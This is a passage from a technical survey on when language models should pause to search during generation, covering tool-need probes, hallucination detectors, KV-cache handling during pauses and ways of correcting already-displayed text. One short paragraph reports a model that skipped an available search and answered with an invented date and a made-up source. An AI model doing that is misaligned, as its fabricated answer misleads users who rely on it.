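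| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe reduced mismatches by 35–77%. The largest reduction was for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, but blocking every call would have achieved most of that reduction.

These figures can also be used to check the tracing. Since the software made the action match the probe's prediction, every remaining mismatch is an error by the probe. On TruthfulQA the probe was wrong about 20% of the time for Qwen3-8B, so failures to read the need are not rare there. The tracing probably understated how common they are, because it included questions that the probe had trained on. On the new questions, Qwen3-8B's own choices were wrong 30.5% of the time and the probe's 19.9%, so the probe was right and the model wrong on at least 10.6% of the questions, or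 a third of the model's mismatches. The same calculation gives at least 45–77% of mismatches for the other three rows. The gap between registering a need and acting on it is therefore real, but on factual questions it may not account for most of the errors.

The same gap can appear in a model's reasoning. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was asked a time-sensitive question and reasoned that it should not use the search tool. It then listed candidate dates from memory while stating that it was unsure, and answered with an invented date and an invented source.

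### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called When2Tool to study the same decision. It has 18 environments, each with its own type of task and tools. Tasks in 15 of them need at most one tool call, and tasks in the other three involve three chained calls. The tasks test whether the model can do a calculation, knows a fact or can follow a procedure without losing track. Each environment has easy, medium and hard versions. Factual questions, for example, range from easy ones about the capital of France to hard ones about invented entities that can't appear in any training data.

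By default the models called tools too often. On 750 easy tasks, the smallest Qwen model made 864 calls and a 70-billion-parameter Llama made 1,482. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive cut calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Qwen3-14B's calls fell from 2,211 to 1,020 over 2,250 test tasks, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

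Asking the models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool helped some Qwen models on easy tasks but broke tool use in the Llama models. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. This looks more like a problem with formatting tool calls than with judging when a tool is needed.

Sun and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a task without tools. With 900 training tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.96 across six models.

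Their method, Probe-and-Prefill, uses the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response. If the predicted probability of need is below a threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. These are the results on the 2,250 single-call tasks with a threshold of 0.5:

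| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy, default → with probe | Calls, default → with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

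On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy fell by almost 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose by 5 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger Llama's results barely changed as the threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, because it mostly didn't follow the instruction in the sentence. The probe's choices therefore can't explain its gain. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

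The probe beat other signals used to choose the same opening sentences. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with its own answer about whether it needed tools, and 85.6% with the probability that it would start its response with a tool call.

### Why need is harder to read on TruthfulQA

In the arithmetic problems and many When2Tool tasks, the wording shows much of the difficulty. Multiplying two numbers in the trillions looks harder than adding 12 and 7, so a probe could do well by detecting large numbers, without detecting anything about the model's limits. The wording of a factual question offers fewer clues. "When did the Velmar Bridge open?" has the same form as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the probe has to detect whether the model has learned the name. TruthfulQA may be harder still, because a model that has learned a popular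 misconception could process the question much like one it can answer correctly.

To check whether their probe was detecting only task difficulty, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe solely to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the second probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the original gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls. The original also had an AUROC of at least 0.83 within each difficulty level. It therefore seems to detect more than difficulty, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may still depend on surface cues.

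On six existing sets of factual questions, probes trained on each set had a lower AUROC, between 0.64 and 0.84. The method still cut Qwen3-4B's searches on 250 HotpotQA questions from 802 to 404, while accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a difference of only seven questions. But telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 367 with no loss of accuracy, so most of the reduction evidently didn't require a probe.

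Better labels might help, because a yes-or-no label from ten runs treats a question the model gets wrong once the same as one it always gets wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) instead trains a probe to predict the probability of a wrong answer, which is 1 − p in the earlier rule for when a lookup is worthwhile.

All these probes read the model's internal states before it starts responding, so they can't assess a specific claim that comes up only as it writes.

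### Finding false details during writing

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, to detect false "entities", which include names, dates, places and citations. The "1934" in the bridge example would be a false entity.

The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which marked each entity in long factual answers from several open models as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two categories counted as hallucinated. The labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the labeling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

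The probe gives each token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to a false entity, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Labels for whole entities cause a problem in training. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and teaching the probe to flag "born" would be a mistake. Obeso and colleagues therefore minimise a combination of two losses:

(1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ × loss(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ loss(y_s, max pᵢ)

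The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities s. The y values are the labels, and aᵢ gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, then increasingly needs only one high score within a false entity.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. Ordinary token entropy reached 0.71, as did a version of semantic entropy adapted for long answers, which groups sampled continuations by meaning. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the language model raised the probe's AUC to 0.90, but the added weights can change what the model writes.

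The linear probe's advantage over token entropy was smaller and less consistent on short trivia answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for entropy, but on the 8-billion-parameter model entropy did slightly better, with 0.94 against 0.92. Testing on short questions can therefore overstate how well probability-based triggers such as FLARE's would work in long answers. Probes trained only on short answers also did worse on long ones, by about 0.10 in AUC.

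The probes worked almost as well on text from other models, with AUC usually falling by only 0.02–0.04. A company could therefore use an open model to monitor a closed one, though it would have to run both. The result also suggests that the probes partly detect the kinds of claims that models often get wrong, such as obscure citations, and not just uncertainty in the model that wrote the text.

They tend to miss false relationships between real things. If the model credits the Velmar Bridge to a real engineer who had nothing to do with it, the engineer's name isn't invented. The labelling sometimes covered whole phrases to catch such errors, but the method doesn't target them.

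Obeso and colleagues used the scores to make models abstain. Software monitored Llama-3.3-70B as it answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. If any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the model and replaced its answer with "I don't know". Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

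False alarms would do much less harm if the same scores triggered a lookup, because each would lead to an unnecessary search rather than the loss of a correct answer. The best probes caught about 70% of false entities in long answers while flagging 10% of true ones. Suppose an answer contains 60 entities, 12 of them false. The software would run about 13 searches, compared with 60 if it checked every entity. About 8 of the searches would be on false entities and 5 on true ones, and the software would miss about 4 errors.

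### Connecting a detector to a lookup

In *CtrlA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a model's activations to decide when it should search. They had the model process the same statements twice, once when told to pretend to be a confident person and once when told to pretend to be an unconfident one. They used the differences in its activations to find a "confidence" direction, without training on labelled mistakes.

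As the model writes, CtrlA measures how far each token's activations point along that direction. It ignores very common words and anything already in the text. If any remaining token scores below a threshold, the software searches and the model rewrites that segment using the results. CtrlA also adds a similar "honesty" direction to the activations throughout, to make the model's output match its internal knowledge more closely.

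With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, CtrlA scored 34.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, about four points more than SeaKR, the next best method. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, which require longer answers, its factual accuracy score was 41.9 without search, 78.6 with one search at the start, 74.8 with FLARE and 83.4 with CtrlA. The single early search produced most of the gain, and CtrlA's searches during the answer added about five points.

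These comparisons don't show how much of CtrlA's lead comes from its trigger, because CtrlA also differs from the other methods in its queries and its honesty adjustment. Removing that adjustment lowered Mistral's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 36.9 to 34.9. In a small test, the confidence direction alone correctly classified 47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. That is encouraging, but recognizing an unanswerable question is easier than finding one wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

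*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a detector trained on real mistakes, but its model corrected itself without a search. One probe finds each factual claim as Gemma-3-12B writes it, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it, then inserts the response into the answer. The researchers also trained the model to handle these prompts, using further probes to compute the reward.

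The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 35 percentage points came from the inserted text's effect on the rest of the answer, which fits the evidence that early errors lead to later ones. Direct fixes and retractions contributed 13 points, and the other 10 came from the trained model's lower rate of hallucination. A small part of the improvement may come from making fewer claims, since answers with inserted corrections contained 59 on average, compared with 64 for the original model.

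The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The model properly corrected only 22% of the false claims the probes caught and retracted another 36%, so it replaced about 12% of all its false claims with correct ones. The model that graded the answers could search the web, but the model writing them could not. A search as soon as a probe flagged a claim could supply the missing facts, so this is the most obvious place to add a lookup, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test that.

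*QuCo-RAG* (2025) decides when to search by checking the model's training data rather than its internal states. It searches when the question names something rare in that data, or when the model writes a claim linking two things that never appear together there. For example, if the model links the Velmar Bridge to 1934 and no document mentions both, the system searches, however confident the model is. This requires access to the training data, which most companies don't publish, and it would miss an error that the data repeats.

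## Suspending and resuming generation

Whichever trigger a system uses, it must be able to pause generation for a search and then resume it. Commercial systems can already do this, because their models can call search tools.

### One search from start to finish

Claude's response reaches a developer's program as a list of blocks, each with a type. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes the blocks for tools that Anthropic runs itself, such as web search. If Claude looked up the Velmar Bridge partway through its answer, the list would contain:

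1. a text block with what Claude has written so far
2. a call block with an ID, the name of the tool and a query such as "Velmar Bridge opening year"
3. a result block with the same ID and the pages that the search found
4. a text block in which Claude continues, with citations

Claude generates the text and the query, and Anthropic's software runs the search and adds the results. The initial text, the query, the results and the text Claude writes after resuming all belong to one turn, so Claude can read the first three in order when it resumes. If the search fails, the request still succeeds, but an error code appears in place of the results. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. In both cases, Claude has no evidence from the search to use.

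When a tool runs on the developer's own computers, Claude's response ends at the call. The developer's program runs the tool, then sends a new request containing the conversation, Claude's unfinished turn and the result. No process has to wait in the meantime, because the next token depends only on the context, and restoring the context is enough to resume.

Anthropic's software can also interrupt a long series of searches and return the unfinished response with the label "pause_turn". Doubt about a claim does not trigger this interruption. The developer sends the response back unchanged and Claude continues, starting with any search that had not yet run. If Claude calls a web search and one of the developer's tools together, the search does not run until the developer returns the tool's result.

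### Reasoning about the result

If a model can reason between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking, it can reason about a search result before it writes its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, Claude reasons once, calls a calculator and then a database, and answers immediately after the second result. With interleaved thinking, Claude also reasons after each result, and works out that $7,500 is 44% above the $5,200 average before it writes anything for the user.

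In the bridge example, interleaved thinking would let Claude consider whether a page giving 1931 is about the right bridge. Without it, the first tokens after the search are part of the visible answer. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, interleaving is automatic with adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model decides how much to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, can't interleave. When the developer runs the tools, their program must send Claude's earlier reasoning back unmodified along with the result, or Claude loses that reasoning.

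Adaptive thinking also limits what an outside trigger can do. Developers can normally force Claude to begin its response with a tool call, so a detector running on another model could, in principle, trigger a search. On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic returns an error if a request forces a tool call while adaptive thinking is on. Other models accept the request but skip their reasoning. Developers can still ask for a search in the instructions, but the model may not run one.

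### Calls after visible text has begun

Anthropic's format lets text and tool calls alternate freely, so a model can search between any two sentences of an answer. OpenAI's formats separate the final answer from everything before it.

OpenAI (2025) published the format of its open gpt-oss models, which write each message in one of three channels. The analysis channel holds the reasoning trace, the final channel holds the answer for the user, and the commentary channel mostly holds calls to the developer's tools. Calls to built-in tools such as the browser normally go in the analysis channel. The model ends a call with one special marker and the whole response with another, and the software stops generation at either. After a call, the software runs the tool, adds the output as a new message and resumes generation. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers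 to keep the reasoning in the context until the model issues a final message.

Before it calls a tool, the model can also write a visible message in the commentary channel, such as a plan of its next steps. The user may therefore see text before a search, but the guide does not assign any tool calls to the final channel. If "1934" needed checking partway through the final answer, the model would have no documented way to search before finishing.

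Newer OpenAI models keep a similar division, and OpenAI labels their messages as commentary or final answer. If GPT-5.5 treats an intermediate update as the final answer, OpenAI's *Conversation state* advises developers to check that they have preserved the label. Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use, can't represent the two kinds of message separately, as OpenRouter's *What's New* points out.

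In both companies' formats, new text goes after the old. A correction to "1934" would appear further down the answer, unless the developer's interface changed the displayed text.

### What happens to the cache

A paused response doesn't use its KV cache while the search runs, but it needs all of it afterwards. Keeping the cache on the GPU takes up memory that other responses could use, since a GPU usually works on many users' responses at once. *INFERCEPT* (Abhyankar, He and colleagues, 2024) compares three options: discard the cache and recompute it later, keep it where it is, or move it to the computer's ordinary memory and back.

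They measure the waste from each option as memory multiplied by time:

- discard: T_fwd × C × M + T_fwd × C_other × M
- keep: T_int × C × M
- move: 2 × T_swap × C_batch × M

C is the number of tokens in the paused context, C_other is the number in the other responses on the GPU, and C_batch is the total. M is the memory each token takes. T_fwd is the time to recompute the paused context, T_swap is the time to move the cache in one direction, and T_int is the length of the pause. Recomputing or moving a cache holds up the other responses, so their memory also counts as wasted. Keeping the cache doesn't delay anyone directly, but it takes up space that could serve other users.

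Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, a token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A 10,000-token context therefore takes up 3.3 GB. Abhyankar and colleagues measured an average wait of 0.69 seconds for searches of Wikipedia, so keeping the cache wastes 3.3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.3 GB-seconds.

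The other two options depend on the hardware and how busy it is. Suppose the other responses hold 90,000 tokens, the GPU can recompute 10,000 tokens per second, and the connection to ordinary memory carries 25 GB per second. The table compares a search with a 28.6-second pause, which is how long Abhyankar and colleagues estimated a person takes to read a chatbot's reply and type the next message.

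| Option | Waste during a 0.69-second search | Waste during a 28.6-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2.3 GB-seconds | 94 GB-seconds |
| Move | 8.6 GB-seconds | 8.6 GB-seconds |
| Discard | 33 GB-seconds | 33 GB-seconds |

On these assumptions, keeping the cache is best for pauses shorter than about 2.6 seconds. Most single searches would probably finish in that time, but a slow tool or a long chain of searches might not.

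In 2024, the usual practice was to discard the cache at a tool call, the worst of the three options for a short search. vLLM, a widely used serving system, did this by treating the call as the end of the request. Abhyankar and colleagues tested it on a mixture of six kinds of interruption and found that recomputation took up 37–40% of the time the GPU spent running the model. Keeping every cache also worked poorly, because paused responses then held nearly half of the GPU's memory more than 60% of the time. But the mixture contained many long pauses, since three of the six kinds involved a person, with average waits of 17 to 29 seconds.

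Their own system, InferCept, estimates the waste for each paused response. It moves the most wasteful caches in the background, as far as the connection allows, and keeps or discards the rest. If it can't predict how long a pause will last, it uses the time already elapsed as its estimate. This achieved 93% of the performance possible when the true length is known. InferCept handled 1.6 to 2 times as many requests as vLLM at a similar speed per token, but only 1.25 times as many for a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, where the model left less room for caches. These comparisons exclude the pause itself, so a user would still wait the full 0.69 seconds for a search.

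### Serving systems in 2026

The 37–40% figure no longer describes ordinary practice. vLLM and SGLang, another common serving system, now leave the cache in memory after a request ends (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*). When the next request arrives, the software compares it with the stored text from the beginning and reuses the cache up to the first difference. If memory runs short, it removes the caches that have been unused longest. Many systems also move caches to ordinary memory before deleting them.

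If a response pauses for less than a second, its cache will often still be intact when it resumes. OpenAI also lets developers mark the end of a reusable stretch of text and choose a guaranteed minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours.

But contexts have grown. Fan and colleagues found a median length of about 132,000 tokens in a large collection of requests from coding agents. A context that long would take up 43 GB in the 80-layer model above, so a busy system may still have to remove part of it during a pause.

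The choice of which part to remove affects how quickly the model can resume. Serving systems usually remove the end of a cached text first, because other requests are more likely to share its beginning. But later tokens take more work to recompute, since each one draws on everything before it. Fan and colleagues approximate the cost of recomputing the token at position i as

c(i) ≈ c_fixed + c_attn × (i + 1)

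where c_fixed is the work that doesn't depend on position and c_attn is the work for each token it draws on. They removed about 30% of the cache for Qwen3-8B, either from the end or from near the beginning. Removing the earlier part made the next request 1.14 times faster with 8,000 tokens of context and 2.93 times faster with 128,000. Their serving system, Penelope, uses this approach but protects beginnings that several requests share. Compared with SGLang, it reduced the average wait for the first new token by up to 60% using GPU memory alone. After a lookup, that wait comes on top of the search.

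### Where the results go

The software can reuse the cache only up to the first change in the text. Search results added at the pause come after everything the model has already processed, so the whole cache remains valid. Anything inserted earlier changes the keys and values of every token after it.

FLARE puts its search results before the user's message and replaces them at each search. Suppose the message and the response so far total 10,000 tokens and each set of results has 500. If the results were added where the response paused, the model would process only those 500 new tokens. With the results in front, it also has to reprocess the other 10,000. Over five searches, ignoring what the model writes in between, it processes 52,500 tokens instead of 2,500. This was a smaller drawback in 2023, when serving systems often recomputed the whole context after a pause anyway. An advantage of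 FLARE's layout is that old results never pile up.

Deleting text from the end takes little computation. If the software removes "1934" and restarts from "It opened in", everything before that point stays in the cache. Correcting an error takes more computation when more of the text after it has to be kept, which is another reason to catch errors early.

Changing a setting between requests, like changing the text, can force the system to reprocess cached tokens. In an example from Anthropic, a developer raised Claude's reasoning budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens between requests, and the system had to reprocess 1,370 cached tokens. The same could happen to a program that asked for more careful reasoning after a surprising search result.

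### The lasting cost of search results

Results added at the pause usually stay in the context for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and also counts the results as input tokens, both for the rest of the turn and in later turns. Its sample response about Claude Shannon's date of birth used one search and 6,039 input tokens, far more than the question alone needs.

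These charges grow faster than the number of searches. Suppose each search adds r tokens and the model resumes after every one. Over n searches, the model reads

r × n(n + 1)/2

tokens of results in total. With r = 5,000, one search costs 5,000 tokens of reading and ten cost 275,000. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact, but ten or more for comparisons or research on several subjects.

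Caching reduces the cost of repeated reading but does not eliminate it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed long-running agents in *Cache Engineering for Agents* and found that reading from the cache made up 82.4% of the total cost of using a model through a developer interface.

Long contexts can also lower accuracy, because the model has to find the relevant sentence among pages of other material. One remedy is to shorten each result before the model reads it. In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to summarise search results for a separate search agent. The summaries made the agent's context 35% shorter and its responses 30.9% faster. Average exact-match accuracy across seven sets of questions rose from 30.3% to 34.7% for an agent with 3 billion parameters and from 43.1% to 44.4% for one with 7 billion.

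The summaries may not fully explain the higher accuracy, because Xu and colleagues also gave their agent five passages per search and up to five searches, compared with three of each for the baseline. But the quality of the summaries clearly mattered. A summary of the Velmar Bridge's history that left out the opening year would be useless to a model searching for that year. When Xu and colleagues skipped the stage that taught the summariser to recognise relevant passages, the smaller agent scored 29.5%, slightly below the baseline, and the larger agent's training collapsed.

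In commercial tools, the model instead writes code to process the results. Anthropic offers this for web searches with Claude 4.6 and later models, so that only the material the code selects enters the context. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* similarly describes the model writing JavaScript to handle large tool outputs. Code can pick out every sentence containing "Velmar" and "opened", but it may miss a page that says the bridge was "inaugurated".

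Another remedy is to remove old results after the model has used them. This shortens the context, but the model must then reprocess everything after the removed text. On 100 research questions, Fu and colleagues found that keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarising the history whenever it reached 48,000 tokens reduced the cost by about 7% but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

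Fu and colleagues therefore leave the text alone and remove the old results' entries from the cache, so the model can no longer use them when generating later tokens. The remaining entries stay valid without recomputation. They may still carry some information from the old results, because the model computed them while it could still read those results. Across three models and four benchmarks, this cost 27.7% less than ordinary summarising, and the average score rose by 1.7 points.

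On one set of research questions, removing old results from the context mainly saved money. It cut the cost per task from 13.5 to 7.1 cents, while accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55%. Accuracy rose to 62% only when Fu and colleagues also renumbered the remaining tokens' positions, which let the model keep searching past its normal length limit. The cost then rose to 10.9 cents.

### Writing while the search runs

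In the methods described so far, the model stops generating at every call, but in asynchronous tool calling it continues while the tool runs. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AsyncFC, a system that does this without extra training. When the model makes a call, the software immediately returns a placeholder for the result, and the model continues generating. It can use the placeholder as an input to another call. The real result arrives later as a new message. If the model needs the result before it can continue, it calls a special function that waits for it.

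Let T_LLM be the time the model spends generating, T_tool the total running time of all the tools, and T_cp the running time of the longest chain of tools that have to wait for one another. The greatest possible speedup is

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

For an answer that takes 10 seconds to generate and needs one 0.69-second search, R is 10.69/10, or about 1.07. If the same answer needs three independent tool calls that take 5 seconds each, R is 25/10, or 2.5. Asynchronous calls therefore save little time on a single quick check and much more on several slow ones.

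On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, AsyncFC made an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol 1.40 times faster than one that ran its tools in sequence. An agent that ran simultaneous calls in parallel but still stopped until they finished was only 1.04 times faster. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 79.0% without AsyncFC to 79.3% with it. On web search tasks with GPT-4o, the speedup was 1.26 times, and accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary calls. With only 31 tasks, that difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The researchers had joined pairs of unrelated questions into single tasks because the originals offered few chances to work on something else during a search, so a user with one question would probably see a smaller speedup.

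These tests scored the finished task and didn't count statements that a later result contradicted, which are the main risk when a model looks something up partway through a visible answer. At 30 tokens per second, a model writes about 20 tokens during a 0.69-second search, enough to follow a wrong opening year for the bridge with a wrong age.

AsyncFC can make this worse because it delivers results only between the model's turns. If the model started a search and then wrote a long answer in a single turn, it would finish the answer before reading the result. Feng and colleagues recommend their system for actions whose output the model doesn't need straight away, such as sending an email or booking a ticket. It is poorly suited to checking a date, because the model may need the date to write the next sentence.

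It is safer for the model to write about something else while it waits. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* suggests starting slow lookups early and answering independent parts of the request while they run. In the bridge example, the model could request the opening year at the start, describe the bridge's design, and give the year once the search returns. This works only if the model recognises, before writing the year, that it needs to look it up, so it doesn't help with an error that a trigger detects afterwards.

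A more ambitious design would let a second process check the answer as the first one writes it. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) run several copies of a model at once and let them read one another's KV caches. In one example, one copy reasons about a problem while another writes a running summary for the user, and neither has to reprocess the other's text. A third copy could perhaps look up each claim in the summary and interrupt the writer when it finds a mistake. Yakushev and colleagues tested their system on live video, video games and computer monitoring, where the model also has to react to new information while doing something else.

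## Using the evidence and repairing the text

In the bridge example, the draft gives the year as 1934, but the source gives 1931. When generation resumes after the search, the result is in the context, but the wrong year may already be on the user's screen. The best way to fix the draft depends mainly on how much of it the user has seen.

### Fixing the sentence

If the interface hasn't shown the sentence yet, the software can discard it and have the model write it again with the source in its context, as FLARE does. The user sees only the rewritten sentence, "It opened in 1931". At 30 tokens per second, a 20-token sentence takes about 0.7 seconds to rewrite, so a 0.69-second search and a rewrite add about 1.4 seconds. However, the interface has to hold back every sentence until the check is over, including the correct ones.

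Readers might not mind the slower display. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people found AI-written text most comfortable to read, and rated its quality highest, when it appeared at 600 words per minute. A model generating 30 tokens per second is roughly twice as fast, so a buffer like TokenFlow's could hold text back without making the display uncomfortably slow.

If "1934" is already on the screen, the software can delete it and the model can write "1931" instead. This makes the finished answer correct, and the wrong year can't affect later tokens because it is no longer in the context. But a user who has already read the sentence has no reason to look back and may still believe the year is 1934. Users who do notice the change may wonder what else has changed.

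An ordinary model can only add tokens at the end, so the software has to delete text for it. Some experimental models can edit their own text. *AutoIndexer* (2026) trains a model to insert, replace and delete text anywhere in its output, and hides the deleted tokens from the model afterwards. *Reviser* (2026) gives small models a delete action. They deleted about three tokens for every 100 new ones, most often common words and punctuation. The paper describes this as local clean-up, not as evidence of better text. A model like this would still need a reason to delete a date, and a search result could provide one.

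The remaining option is an open correction further down the answer, such as "Correction: the bridge opened in 1931, not 1934." Unlike a silent change, it tells a user who has read the wrong year that it was wrong. It also makes the answer longer and interrupts what the user is reading. Both years stay in the context, so the model could still draw on the wrong one, and the continued influence effect suggests that the reader may do so too.

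People seem to dislike explicitly labelled corrections. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for devices such as smartwatches, in which a tiny model on the device writes the first few words of an answer and a large model elsewhere continues it. The user sees the opening immediately, so the large model can't withdraw it. When an opening was wrong, the large model recovered in one of three styles: a sentence beginning "Correction:", a short bridging sentence that led naturally to the right answer, or a joke that treated the mistake as a deliberate detour. Among fifteen participants, the bridging sentence ranked highest and the labelled correction lowest.

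The participants ranked the responses by preference, but the study didn't test what they believed afterwards. A smooth transition that doesn't mark 1934 as wrong could leave a reader believing it. Cheng and colleagues consider the labelled correction most appropriate when the stakes are high. They also found that waiting longer made corrections more common. The large model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word ones and 16.4% of sixteen-word ones.

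A system that openly corrects itself doesn't necessarily lose its users' trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), about 100 people used a social chatbot that gave them misinformation. The chatbot kept more trust when it corrected itself than when a web page or a second chatbot corrected it. Some participants took the correction as a sign that the chatbot updates its sources when it is wrong.

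In the reasoning trace, the model can write the correction and continue, and the only drawback for the reader is the delay. But the model still has to revise its reasoning to fit the correction, and experiments with interrupted reasoning suggest that models often don't.

### New information in the middle of reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when a problem changes while a model is working on it. They altered maths and programming problems, then supplied an update that restored the original version. In the altered version of one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changes the minimum score to 1. The model couldn't get the right answer without using the update.

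The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace at set points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the update and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

At the 30% point, roughly 80% of the errors that followed an update came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and returns to solving the old problem. In the jury example, a model repeated the correction, noted that the problem had originally said otherwise, and went back and forth between the two versions. This happened even though the instructions had told the models to expect updates. OpenAI's gpt-oss showed little self-doubt compared with the Qwen3 and Magistral models.

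Adding a short passage after the update repaired much of the damage. The passage, written in the model's voice, stated that the model had verified that the update came from the user and now needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the drop in accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, two easier sets of maths problems, but only reduced it on programming problems and on AIME, a harder maths competition. A reworded version worked about as well, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

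With this addition, continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again. A model that restarts at the 90% point writes about 190% of the original trace in total. On programming problems, gpt-oss never needed more than 110%, and its accuracy was about the same wherever the update came.

These models received the updates without requesting them. A model that has just searched for the Velmar Bridge's opening year may accept 1931 more readily, because the search was meant to return a date and there was already some reason to doubt the model's own. The study also covered only maths and programming, with one update per problem.

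Every update was also true, which limits how well the repair would work for search. The repair labeled the new information as reliable, but software has no basis for labeling a web page that way when nobody has checked it. If it did so anyway, the model would probably accept more wrong results along with more right ones.

### How a result shifts the model's answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far a proposed answer from outside moves a model. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open models, using problems with answers they could check exactly. Before showing a model any evidence, they measured the probability q(y) that it gave to each possible answer y. Their law describes the new probability after evidence e proposes an answer v:

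p(y | e) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp(φ(y))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior weight w, which they write as 1 + a, controls how much the model's earlier probabilities count. The evidence tilt φ(y) is the extra support that the evidence gives to an answer. In the simplest version it is zero for every answer except v. Comparing v with the true answer t then gives

log(p(v)/p(t)) = w × log(q(v)/q(t)) + φ(v)

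A model that followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would have w = 1. It would keep its earlier odds in full and add the weight of the evidence.

Suppose the model correctly remembers that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931, and considers this ten times as probable as 1964. A search then returns a news item about the bridge reopening in 1964, with a tilt of 2 towards that year. With w = 0.4, the log odds for 1964 are

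0.4 × log(1/10) + 2 ≈ −0.92 + 2 = 1.08

Since e^1.08 is about 2.9, the model now gives the wrong year odds of about 3 to 1. With w = 1, the log odds are −2.30 + 2 = −0.30, so 1931 stays ahead at about 1.35 to 1.

On arithmetic problems, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested this way, so every model underweighted its earlier view. The weight also depended on how the evidence arrived. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the answer and from 0 to 0.44 when the same answer came as a tool result, which is how search results normally arrive. Every model had a lower prior weight for the tool result than for the user's statement.

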